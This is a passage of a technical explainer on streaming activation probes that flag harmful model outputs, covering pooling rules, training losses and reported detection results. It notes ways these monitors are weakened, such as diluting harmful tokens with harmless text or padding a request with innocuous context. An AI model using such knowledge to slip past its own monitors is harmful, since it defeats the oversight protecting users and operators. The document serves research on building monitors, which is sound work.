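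Besides the mean, the maximum and the last token, they tried the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens. They also tried a softmax probe, which weights each token's score by exp(z_t/5) and so favours high scores without ignoring the others. The sixth was an attention probe, which learns one set of weights for scoring tokens and another for deciding how much each token counts:

z = Σ_t a_t·(θ_v·h_t), with a_t = exp(θ_q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(θ_q·h_s)

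where h_t holds the activations at position t.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best and scored similarly, while the last-token probe did consistently badly. The maximum probe came close to the best only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token, whereas the maximum depends on single words. The ranking may therefore not hold for responses with one harmful passage near the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

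A monitor can't simply run a pooled score of this kind on a growing response, because earlier harmless tokens can dilute the harmful ones. Suppose a mean probe gives every harmless token of the pesticide answer a logit of -3 and every harmful token a logit of 3. These scores separate the tokens perfectly, but after 250 harmless tokens and 150 harmful ones the mean is still -0.75, a probability of 0.32, so at a threshold of 0.5 the monitor never flags the answer. The maximum flags it at token 251, and the highest 40-token average about 20 tokens later. McKenzie and colleagues found that embedding a high-stakes request in harmless text could similarly lower their attention probe's score. In their example, a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary came before one for instructions on harassing people.

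Attention adds a different problem, because a token's score may mean little without its weight. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had the highest token score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. A streaming monitor that used the token scores directly might have flagged "jammer". If it used the pooled score instead, every new token would change the weights of the earlier ones, and the probe wasn't trained to score prefixes correctly.

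Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, show how much the pooling rule matters even when the weights stay the same. They trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They classified only prompts, so they did not test output monitoring.

They trained their basic probe on the average activation of each prompt and also scored averages at test time. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. They explain that the dangerous part of a long prompt may be a tiny fraction of the text, so it has little effect on the average.

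For a linear probe, the score of the average activation equals the average of the token scores, so the same weights can also score single tokens. The researchers did this at test time and smoothed the results:

EMA_t = 0.5·σ(w·h_t) + 0.5·EMA_(t-1), with EMA_0 = 0

The final score was the highest EMA_t. With the same weights, the probe's performance now fell between that of separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. In the five-token example, the smoothed scores are 0.06, 0.28, 0.27, 0.58 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the response at the onset.

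This smoothed score uses only earlier tokens, so a monitor could compute it during generation. Another of their probes performed about as well as the smoothed probe but would need more computation to run during generation. It appended a question about biological weapons to the prompt and read the activations at the end of the question, so a monitor would have to process the question again for every new prefix. The researchers did not test any of their probes against attackers trying to evade them.

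### What the labels leave undetermined

A rule that can run on prefixes may still learn the wrong timing. Suppose two scorers are run on the pesticide answer. The early scorer gives 0.95 at every position, including the advice about gloves. The on-time scorer gives 0.05 up to token 250 and 0.95 from the onset, so its scores match the correct verdict at every position. The table shows each scorer's loss when the exchange is labeled "harmful".

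| Rule | Early scorer | On-time scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Label copying | 20.5 | 756.6 |
| Last token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative maximum | 20.5 | 756.6 |

None of the rules penalises the early scorer for firing 250 tokens too soon. The maximum and the last-token rule give both scorers the same loss, and the other three give the on-time scorer a higher loss. Under the maximum, a scorer that stayed at 0.05 until the final token and then jumped to 0.95 would also have a loss of 0.05. The cumulative maximum does penalise firing that late, but only because it rewards firing as early as possible. More harmful exchanges of the same kind would not help, since each one would again produce either a tie or a lower loss for the early scorer.

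Training penalizes early flags only through harmless exchanges. Suppose the data also contain a harmless response of 400 tokens with the same prompt and the same first 250 tokens. Under the maximum, the early scorer now has a loss of 3.0 on this response, while the on-time scorer can still have a loss of 0.05. The loss is then lowest when the score stays low in the opening and rises in the harmful passage, although nothing determines where in that passage it should rise.

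With label copying, the best score for the shared opening is 0.5, as the previous section derived. The cumulative maximum gives a lower value. Suppose the opening has a constant score o, the harmful passage scores higher, and the rest of the harmless response scores no higher than o. The harmful exchange then pushes o up at 250 positions, until its own passage takes over as the maximum. The harmless exchange pushes o down at all 400, because the monitor can't take back a flag. The part of the loss that depends on o is

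-250·log(o) - 400·log(1 - o)

which is smallest at o = 250/650, or about 0.38. So the cumulative maximum reduces the penalty for waiting but doesn't remove it.

These corrections need harmless exchanges that begin like harmful ones. If almost every suspicious prompt in the training set leads to a harmful response, a scorer can give the prompt itself a high harm score with little penalty in training. The choice of harmless examples then affects whether the monitor learns when harm begins more than the pooling rule does.

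### Accuracy on bags and accuracy on instances

A low loss on exchanges is therefore weak evidence that the individual positions are classified correctly. Carbonneau and colleagues illustrate this with two decision boundaries that both classify every bag correctly, only one of which is right about every instance. Once a classifier has found one positive instance in a positive bag, further mistakes there don't affect the bag's label, but a single false positive makes a whole negative bag wrong. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the instances in every negative bag therefore gets all of those bags wrong. At that rate, a streaming monitor would have four false positives in each harmless 400-token response and would cut off every one of those responses.

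Accuracy on tokens and accuracy on whole exchanges can differ further when exchanges vary in length. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out that misclassifying a small bag (here, a short exchange) affects accuracy on instances (tokens) less than misclassifying a large one, although both errors affect accuracy on bags equally.

Sound detection researchers can directly measure the gap between naming sounds and locating them, because their test recordings mark when each sound occurs. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained networks on 50,030 ten-second recordings of vehicles and warning sounds, with labels only for whole recordings. They tested both whether each network named the right sounds and whether it placed them in the right one-second segments.

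Mean pooling was the best of the five at naming sounds, with an F1 score of 50.0%. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found.) On segments, it found 48.5% of the true ones, but only 36.0% of those it marked were correct. Maximum pooling had a higher precision on segments, 49.0%, but found only 27.7% of the true ones. We would expect these errors from the gradients, because mean pooling spreads a label over too many positions and maximum pooling concentrates it on too few.

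Attention pooling also marked many wrong segments, with a precision of 36.8%. Wang and colleagues traced this to recordings without the target sound. Training can give such a recording a correctly low score by shifting the attention weights onto low-scoring moments, while other moments keep high scores. A larger network trained on more than two million recordings did better overall, but mean pooling still produced more segment errors than there were true segments.

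They recommend a rule called linear softmax, which weights each probability by itself:

p = Σ_t p_t² / Σ_t p_t

When an exchange is labelled harmful, linear softmax raises token scores above p/2 and lowers those below it. None of the five basic rules lowers any score in a harmful exchange. For the five-token exchange, p is 0.66, so training would lower the scores of tokens 1 and 3, which are below 0.33, and raise those of tokens 2, 4 and 5. Linear softmax had the best F1 on segments, 43.7%, but it would still raise the score of the harmless token 2, because it too reinforces scores that are already high.

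A pooling rule can also fit the standard assumption in theory but fail in practice. Noisy-or pooling treats each instance as an independent chance of a positive, so the pooled probability is p = 1 - (1 - p_1)·...·(1 - p_T). *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) found that maximum pooling could locate speech sounds and other sound events but noisy-or could not. In a long response, noisy-or could fit the label "harmful" without any token standing out, because 400 tokens that each score 0.01 give a pooled probability of 0.98.

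*Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* (2022) compares training on labels that mark when each sound occurs with multiple-instance learning on labels for whole recordings. Counting all sound events together, the F-score was 42.78% with timed labels and 33.06% with recording-level labels. When every type of sound counted equally, recording-level labels did better, with 15.04% against 11.24%. The best rule for pooling scores over time depended on a sound's duration. The maximum worked best for brief sounds such as cutlery, and the average for long ones such as a large vehicle. These networks could use a whole recording to judge each moment, so the figures don't predict how large the gap would be for a monitor that sees only the tokens generated so far.

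Label copying does better in this literature than its crude assumption suggests. Carbonneau and colleagues compared methods on 58 problems built from images, bird recordings and newsgroup posts. The two best at classifying instances both started from copied labels. One used those labels unchanged, and the other repeatedly replaced them with its own predictions and retrained until the labels stopped changing. Methods that optimised accuracy on bags did worse, even though copying mislabels most posts in the positive newsgroup bags, where only 3.7% of posts on average were positive.

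The newsgroup result probably doesn't transfer to exchanges where the harm comes late. The positive newsgroup bags were padded with posts on unrelated subjects, and the same kinds of posts appeared in negative bags, where their correct labels outweighed the copied ones. The advice about gloves in the pesticide answer, however, shares a prompt and a topic with the harm that follows. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers trained on copied labels matched the best specialised methods once the witness rate exceeded 50%. Most harmful responses in Lenin and colleagues' data are far above that rate. The pesticide answer's rate is only 150/400, or 37.5%, and its wrong labels all fall on the opening, which makes the monitor more likely to fire too soon.

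## How does a softmax-weighted loss handle harmless openings of harmful exchanges?

Copying an exchange's label to every position causes most of its problems in the harmless openings of harmful exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues train a probe with a loss designed for this case. Every position still gets the label of the whole exchange, but positions with high scores count for much more in the loss than positions with low scores. If the probe already scores an opening as harmless, the "harmful" label should have little effect on how it learns to score that opening.

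### A score averaged over 16 tokens

At each position, the researchers join the activations from all layers of the monitored model into one long list, from which the linear probe computes its logit z_t. Logits for single tokens are noisy, so training uses the mean of the latest M logits:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t-1) + ... + z_(t-M+1))/M, with M = 16

Suppose the tokens of a harmless text have logits of -3, except for one technical word with a logit of 10. Scored on its own, that word would get a probability above 0.999, which would stop the response. The mean logit over 16 tokens, including that word, is -2.19, which gives a probability of 0.10. Cunningham and colleagues reason that real harm produces consistent evidence over many tokens, so the mean stays high.

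Harm takes time to show up in the mean logit over a 16-token window. If the logits in the pesticide answer are -3 before the onset at token 251 and 3 from there on, the mean reaches 0 at token 258. Averaging also makes the training signal less precise, because the last 15 harmless tokens share windows with harmful ones. When training on the label raises the score of such a window, it also raises the logits of the harmless tokens in it.

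The loss skips the first 15 positions, where the window isn't full yet. For a text shorter than 16 tokens, the researchers average all its tokens and make a single prediction. In use, the monitor replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

### Weights that come from the scores

With ℓ for the binary cross-entropy and σ for the sigmoid, the loss for one exchange is

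loss = Σ_t w_t·ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The weights are a softmax of the smoothed logits, so they are positive and sum to one. Take an exchange with just four scored positions, whose smoothed logits are -3, -2, 0 and 2, and a temperature τ of 1:

| Smoothed logit | -3 | -2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.862 |
| Cross-entropy if the label is "harmful" | 3.05 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
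| Cross-entropy if the label is "harmless" | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.24. Equal weights would give 1.50, mostly because of the two low scores at the start. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 1.92, compared with 0.75 for equal weights, because the single high score dominates. The weighted loss therefore penalizes the same four scores lightly in a harmful exchange and heavily in a harmless one, which suits a monitor that ends the response at its first flag.

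The temperature τ sets how unequal the weights are. At τ = 0.5, the highest score would have a weight of 0.98, which is close to using the maximum alone. At τ = 5, the highest score would have a weight of 0.40 and the lowest 0.15, which is closer to label copying. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

They make the weights asymmetric because of the pair of exchanges that share a harmless opening, where copied labels lead to a score of 0.5. They also consider weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit, so that confident scores of either kind would count most. They reject this because it would penalize a probe for confidently and correctly scoring an opening as harmless. In the example, softmax weights based on absolute values would give the position with a logit of -3 a weight of 0.56 and raise the loss for a harmful exchange to 2.19.

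The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues applies similar weights to the logits and makes one prediction for the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues apply them to the losses, so every position keeps its own prediction and the weights are needed only in training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that attention probes, which still use softmax weights when scoring new texts, flagged long harmless prompts too often. To address this, they replaced the softmax with a maximum during scoring. A monitor trained with the weighted loss doesn't need this fix, because later tokens can't change the weight of an earlier score.

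### A gradient the paper leaves open

Does the weighted loss leave a low-scoring opening alone, or does it actively push its score down? The formula for the loss doesn't settle this. A logit affects the loss both through its own cross-entropy and through the weights, and a programmer can let training take account of the weights or treat them as constants. With everything included, the derivative for position i is

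w_i·(σ(z̄_i) - y) + (w_i/τ)·(ℓ_i - loss)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy gradient, scaled by the weight. The second term arises because raising one logit moves weight toward that position and away from the others. If the position's cross-entropy is higher than the weighted average, giving it more weight raises the loss, so this term pushes its logit down. Treating the weights as constants removes the second term.

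The table shows how strongly one training step pushes each smoothed logit upward when the exchange is harmful. Negative numbers are downward pushes.

| Smoothed logit | Equal weights | Softmax weights as constants | Softmax weights included |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.238 | 0.006 | -0.011 |
| -2 | 0.220 | 0.014 | -0.016 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.201 |

If the gradient treats the softmax weights as constants, a "harmful" label still raises the scores in the opening, though at the position scored -3 the push is about 40 times weaker than with equal weights. If the gradient also includes the weights' dependence on the scores, the label lowers those scores instead, making the probe more confident that the opening is harmless.

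Including the weights has a drawback in harmless exchanges. If the same four scores came from a harmless exchange, training would push the position at 2 down by 0.94, but the position at 0 up by 0.08 and the one at -3 up by 0.01. Raising the low scores takes weight away from the high score, which reduces the loss without correcting the high score. The large downward push should normally outweigh the upward ones, but training would still raise low scores that were already correct.

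Cunningham and colleagues do not specify which version they used. Neither do He and colleagues, who restate the loss in an appendix, although Cunningham and Wei co-wrote both papers. Standard training software includes the weights in the gradient calculation unless the programmer blocks them, so that version is perhaps more likely. A third-party summary of the conference paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists no public code that could settle the question. The summary also describes a single cross-entropy on a weighted average of the logits, but the January 2026 text states that the weights apply to the losses and not to the logits, so the summary may be wrong.

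### When the opening still gets pushed up

The loss gives negligible weight to tokens that score well below the highest in the same exchange. Cunningham and colleagues write that it gives negligible weight to tokens with negative logits, which is not strictly true. Logits of -3, -2, 0 and 2 have the same weights as -8, -7, -5 and -3, because subtracting 5 from every logit cancels out in the softmax. The last token gets 86% of the weight in both cases, even though its logit is negative in the second.

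If all the logits in a harmful exchange are equally low, all the weights are equal. With four positions at -3, each has a weight of 0.25 and gets an upward push of 0.238, the same as it would get from label copying with an averaged loss. Including the weights in the gradient makes no difference here, because every position's cross-entropy equals the average. A probe that hasn't yet learned to tell the harmful passage from the opening is in a similar situation, so training may well start out as label copying.

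This weakness is hard to avoid because it comes from making the weights sum to one, which is necessary for training the probe. If the weights didn't have to sum to one and each position counted in proportion to its own predicted probability of harm, a harmful exchange with low scores throughout would add almost nothing to the loss. The probe could then get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless. When the weights sum to one, the loss on a harmful exchange can't fall below the cross-entropy at the highest-scoring position, so the probe can only get a low loss by scoring at least one position high.

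What then brings the opening down is, once again, a harmless exchange that starts the same way. Suppose a harmful and a harmless exchange both have T positions. The last m positions of the harmful one are harmful and have a logit h, and every other position in either exchange has a logit o. Ignore the smoothing and treat the weights as constants. The upward push on each position of the shared opening, divided by the downward push, is

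T / [(T - m)·exp(o) + m·exp(h)]

A logit z corresponds to odds of exp(z), so this ratio is 1 divided by the average odds in the harmful exchange. If every logit is 0, the average is 1 and the pushes balance, as they do with copied labels. Once the probe learns to score the harmful passage higher, the average rises above 1 and the opening's score starts to fall. It can keep falling as long as m·exp(h) is greater than T.

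For the pesticide answer, with 150 harmful tokens out of 400, this requires a probability above 0.73 on the harmful passage. That condition is easy to meet, which supports Cunningham and colleagues' argument. It is harder to meet when a long exchange contains only a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens out of 3,000 are harmful, the probability must exceed 0.993. If it reached only 0.95, the probability on the shared opening would settle at 0.47, barely below the 0.5 that label copying gives, because the tiny weights on the 2,980 opening tokens add up.

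In such an exchange, whether the opening's scores are pushed up or down depends on whether the gradient includes the weights. When the opening scores -3 and the harmful passage scores 3, the opening has 27% of the total weight. If the weights are treated as constants, the label "harmful" pushes the opening's scores up by a total of 0.26, more than seven times as much as it pushes up the harmful passage's scores. If the gradient includes the weights, the same label pushes the opening's scores down by a total of 0.33.

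Of the two invented scorers from the previous section, the early one gives 0.95 throughout the pesticide answer, and the on-time one gives 0.05 up to the onset of harm and 0.95 afterwards. Without smoothing, the weighted loss is 0.051 for the early scorer and 0.065 for the on-time one. Under label copying, the on-time scorer's loss was much higher than the early scorer's. The weighted loss removes nearly all of that penalty for waiting, but waiting still doesn't lower the loss.

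The on-time scorer gets a lower loss because of the harmless exchange with the same 250-token opening. If the early scorer gives that opening 0.95 and the rest of the harmless response 0.05, its combined loss for the two exchanges is 3.04, while the on-time scorer's is 0.12. The loss therefore depends on suitable harmless examples as much as the simpler rules do, but it makes much better use of them.

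The loss can also give the most weight to the wrong tokens. If a word in the opening, such as the name of a pesticide, gets the highest score in a harmful exchange, training mainly raises that word's score. Smoothing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an opening can mention the pesticide many times within 16 tokens. As with the maximum, only harmless exchanges containing the same words can correct the mistake.

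Other researchers have tried to improve the weighting. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes Cunningham and colleagues' loss as needing less compute than making token labels from sampled continuations. The report's own loss, which trains detectors for both unsafe and hallucinated responses, also emphasises tokens with high predicted risk but multiplies in an adaptive factor. One stated purpose is to stop a harmful response's label from pushing every prefix toward "risky", as the softmax weights alone do when all the scores are equally low.

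### How well the probe stopped attacks

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model. They used about a quarter of their exchange data and found that more examples did not help. For testing, they collected about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons out of a model. None of these testers' exchanges were used in training. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens and set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

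A language model graded each complete response against a list of key information, and further filters removed refusals. An attack counted as successful if the response was harmful and the classifier never flagged it. With activations from all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, or roughly 100 of the 7,000 exchanges. Using only every second layer raised the rate, and using only every fourth raised it further.

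The probe takes little compute, yet at the same refusal rate it outperformed the smaller of two separate text classifiers and almost matched the larger, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Training the probe with either smoothing or softmax weights made attacks succeed less often, and training with both worked best. Cunningham and colleagues call the combination "crucial for performance" in one version of their abstract. Among window sizes from 1 to 64 tokens, sizes around 16 worked best. Presumably, a very short window lets single words sway the score, while a very long one dilutes a short harmful passage.

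The smoothed softmax loss also beat the cumulative maximum and Sharma and colleagues' gradual blend. The researchers smoothed the logits for those two rules as well, so smoothing doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the softmax weights give every position some gradient, not only the highest-scoring one. The softmax loss also counts an early high score only once, not again at every later position.

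These experiments show that the loss produces a better detector of attacks, but they don't test the reason Cunningham and colleagues give for it, which is that a harmless opening can keep a low score. A flag at any moment counts as a success, so a probe would get a perfect result if it flagged every attack during the harmless opening, or only at the last token, after the user had read the whole answer. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this way of counting may make the attack success rate look lower than it is.

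The threshold doesn't reveal early flags either, because WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversations, which seldom begin like an attack on a weapons filter. A probe could give high scores to openings that resemble these attacks without refusing more of WildChat. Requests from working scientists are a harder test because they share much of their vocabulary with the attacks. The probe raised more flags on these requests than the separate classifiers did, despite equal refusal rates on WildChat. Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs would test the claim about openings much more directly.

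### The same loss on open models

He and colleagues trained probes with this loss on three open models, under the name SWiM (sliding window mean), and compared them with probes that pool the token scores into one score. Their main measure is a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the lowest rates.

In the chemical-weapons tests, the weighted loss did clearly better than a softmax probe that pools logits. Averaged over seven collections of harmless text, it scored 78.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 67.0% for the softmax probe. Most of the gain came from academic and textbook material. On ordinary WildChat conversations, the two scored almost the same. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting the losses, because the softmax probe also lacked smoothing.

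The result was different on a biological-weapons test that combines Cunningham and colleagues' 7,000 attack exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. On Qwen3-8B, the weighted loss scored 86.7%. A probe from Kramár and colleagues, which computes attention-weighted averages within short windows and takes the highest, scored 93.2%. A simple mean over the whole exchange scored over 94%, though it can't give a final score until the response is complete. Cunningham and colleagues found that the weighted loss did better on Claude Sonnet 4 than other ways of training a score for every token, but this doesn't imply that it does better than pooled probes.

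The weighted loss also lost its lead on the "high-stakes" conversations from McKenzie et al.'s study. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 65.9% over six test sets, compared with 67.7% for the softmax probe. He et al. suspect that this is partly because "high-stakes" is more loosely defined. They also point to the shorter texts, which average about 300 tokens, a tenth of the length of the weapons exchanges, and so give a streaming probe less context for recognising sustained intent.

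## Why do technical words cause false alarms, and what reduces them?

The softmax-weighted loss trains a probe mainly on the highest-scoring parts of an exchange, and a single technical word can produce a high score. In one example from He and colleagues, a novelist asks for believable names for fictional diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with this loss wrongly flags the request because of such terms.

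Labelling only whole exchanges allows this shortcut. When an exchange is labelled harmful, a loss that depends on the highest scores is low if anything in the exchange scores high. A word that often accompanies harm is enough, and a linear probe can probably learn such a word more easily than the purpose of a request. *SingProbe Technical Report* adds that the weights come from the probe's own scores, which are unreliable early in training. Words that score high by chance then get extra weight.

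Only harmless training exchanges that contain the same technical words can correct a probe's score for those words. Suppose "nerve agent" occurs in 90 harmful training exchanges and 10 harmless ones, and every token is given the label of its exchange. A probe that recognised only this phrase would minimise its loss by scoring it 0.9. It would give the same score in real traffic, where students and historians who use the phrase may outnumber attackers a thousand to one.

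### Wording, topic and purpose

Some probes are only slightly more accurate than a classifier that counts words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the probes were over 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, was over 95% accurate on most of the same datasets.

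The researchers then had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. Most of these false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, so the probes had partly learned the typical form of a harmful request. They had also learned alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

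The harmless training prompts came from general instruction collections, so training did little to make the probes learn anything subtler. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested similarly trained probes on a harder contrast, using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, a request to deploy a malicious program shares much of its vocabulary with a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation.

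On the main set of 70 pairs, probes for five models detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They rarely blocked harmless XSTest prompts, so alarming words alone don't explain the result. The probes scored the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a monitor needs one threshold for all topics, and a legitimate request about malware can score higher than a harmful request about something else.

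Schwarz trained probes on labelled pairs of this kind, and the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original training data had not required the probes to use it. The SingProbe team builds this contrast into its data by having one model write harmful prompts and another write harmless prompts with similar vocabulary. It also pairs harmful prompts with both harmful responses and refusals, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the response's label.

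Adding harmless examples to the training data can also shift false alarms to other kinds of prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained probes on data that included many harmless requests with alarming words. They set the threshold so that a probe flagged as many alarming-sounding harmless prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, the share of harmful prompts that a linear probe caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. But the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused only 4% of them. One of these prompts presented a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science as part of a fictitious system upgrade.

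### Averaging the eight highest windows

He and colleagues argue that better data are not enough. Cunningham and colleagues had already trained on plenty of harmless scientific text, and false alarms persisted. This is a good reason to try another loss, though it doesn't prove that the loss is at fault, since the added text may have been the wrong kind.

Their method, SC-TopK, starts from the same 16-token means z̄_t as the softmax-weighted loss. It then averages the K highest means in the exchange and compares that single score with the label:

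z_seq = (1/K)·Σ z̄_t over the K highest windows, with K = 8

loss = ℓ(y, σ(z_seq))

The aim is to base a harmful verdict on several windows. In a harmless exchange, even the eight most suspicious windows must score low. The table shows the effect of the averaging when every other token in a long exchange has a logit of -3.

| Passage | Highest token | Highest 16-token mean | Mean of the eight highest windows |
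|---|---|---|---|
| One word with a logit of 10 | 10 | -2.19 | -2.19 |
| 16 tokens with a logit of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 30 tokens with a logit of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A monitor that used the highest token score would give the single word a much higher probability than the 30-token passage. Averaging over windows reverses the order, with probabilities of 0.10 for the word and 0.73 for the passage. The reversal comes entirely from the 16-token mean, since averaging the top eight changes neither number.

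This is because the windows overlap. Adjacent windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight adjacent windows cover only 23 tokens. A single word appears in 16 windows, so the scores of all eight "supporting" windows can come from the same word. For one uniform passage like those in the table, the top-eight average differs from the highest window's score only if the passage is 10 to 22 tokens long.

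Averaging the top eight windows may also help because softmax weights can be too spread out in a long exchange, as well as too concentrated on a single window, which is the problem He et al. describe. Suppose a harmless exchange of 3,000 tokens has eight windows with a logit of 1, while the rest have -3. The softmax gives those eight windows only 13% of the total weight, because almost 3,000 low-scoring windows share the remainder. SC-TopK trains on the eight alone and pushes their scores down about eight times as hard, or three times as hard if the gradient also flows through the softmax weights. A false alarm in a long technical document therefore has much more influence on training.

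In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, performance rose as K increased from 4 to 8 and fell again at 16.

### Penalising uneven scores in harmless exchanges

The method also adds a penalty called segment variance regularisation, or SegVar. It gives each window a weight that grows with its score and then computes the weighted variance of the scores:

p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

μ = Σ p_t·z̄_t / Σ p_t

SegVar = Σ p_t·(z̄_t - μ)² / Σ p_t

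If all four windows of a harmless exchange have a logit of -1, the penalty is 0. If three have a logit of -3 and one has a logit of 5, the weights are 0.18 for each low window and 0.92 for the high one. The weighted mean μ is 2.02 and the penalty is 14.95. The training loss multiplies the penalty by λ = 0.01, so the high logit adds about 0.15 to the loss.

He and colleagues write that the penalty favours evidence that forms a continuous stretch of text. The formula penalises differences in score between windows regardless of their order, so it doesn't favour continuous stretches directly. However, neighbouring windows already have similar scores because they overlap.

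The complete loss applies the penalty only if the label y is 0:

loss = ℓ(y, σ(z_seq)) + λ·(1 - y)·SegVar

Scores should often vary within a harmful exchange. A user may make a harmful request, receive several paragraphs of harmless background and then get the dangerous details. Penalising the variance in such an exchange would push the scores of the harmful passages towards those of the background. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to all exchanges, detection usually got worse.

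The deployed probe smooths the scores again with a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1. In the pesticide answer, with logits of -3 before the onset and 3 after it, this second smoothing makes the score reach 0 at token 266 instead of token 258. He et al. tried weights from 0.1 to 0.7 and got the best detection with 0.1. Their measures don't count this delay, so they can't show whether the extra smoothing is worth it.

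### How much the new loss helped

He et al. trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For the chemical-weapons data, a language model combined rules about permitted chemistry with different user personas and persuasion tactics. It wrote a harmful and a harmless request for each combination, so the training set already included legitimate questions on related topics. They tested the probes on 895 red-teaming attacks and on harmless material such as graduate-level science questions and chemistry chats.

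Their main measure is again the AUROC restricted to low false-positive rates. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) shows why such measures are needed. It gives the example of a deployed classifier that had an ordinary AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

In the biological-weapons tests on Llama, the restricted AUROC rose from 65.35% with the softmax-weighted loss to 82.15% with SC-TopK, averaged over two test sets. One contains attacks and ordinary WildChat conversations, and the other, an in-house set, contains only conversations about biology. On Qwen, the score rose from 86.66% to 94.07% on the first set and from about 35% to 66.88% on the biology set. The method therefore helped most where harmful and harmless exchanges share a vocabulary, which is good evidence that it weakens the shortcut.

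The most prominent result that He and colleagues report is a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, "relative to strong streaming baselines". If this is a relative gain, it would raise a rate of 50% to 68%. If it is in percentage points, it would raise the same rate to 86%. It may be in points, because the 16.80% gain in restricted AUROC reported alongside it is a rise from 65.35% to 82.15%.

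The chemical-weapons results are more modest. The table gives the average restricted AUROC and its standard deviation, in percent.

| Training loss | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 78.93 ± 1.06 | 73.45 ± 0.96 | 76.41 ± 0.23 |
| Eight highest windows | 80.96 ± 2.83 | 75.52 ± 0.94 | 77.60 ± 1.16 |
| Eight highest windows, penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.68 ± 2.56 | 76.22 ± 0.32 | 78.14 ± 0.90 |
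| Eight highest windows, penalty on all exchanges | 80.95 ± 2.37 | 74.69 ± 0.11 | 76.95 ± 0.51 |

On Llama, the full method's gain of 2.75 points is about the size of the variation between runs, so that result alone is not convincing. The gains on Qwen and Gemma are larger relative to their standard deviations, although He and colleagues give the deviation for the Qwen baseline as 0.96 in one place and 1.96 in another. Two larger Qwen models gained about 3.5 points each. The method therefore probably gives a real improvement of two or three points.

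The penalty's own contribution is less certain. It adds 0.5 to 0.7 points to the top-eight average, less than that method's standard deviation on every model. But the researchers also added it to the softmax-weighted loss and to a rolling-window probe, and the average rose in all nine combinations of method and model. These comparisons share training and test data, so they aren't independent.

The most direct test of the keyword problem showed only a small gain. He et al. placed 64 alarming biological terms in innocent requests such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations. This gave them 448 prompts that a language model judged clearly innocent. Every probe and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary tests. On the ordinary tests, SC-TopK beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.53 AUROC points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, but another probe did better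 on both models.

On McKenzie and colleagues' general high-stakes conversations, SC-TopK improved on the softmax-weighted loss by about a point or less. It scored 66.5% on Llama, while a fine-tuned classifier scored 74.0%, but in the chemical tests it beat the fine-tuned classifier by about ten points. The shorter texts and looser definition of "high-stakes" may again explain the difference.

### Which activations should a probe read?

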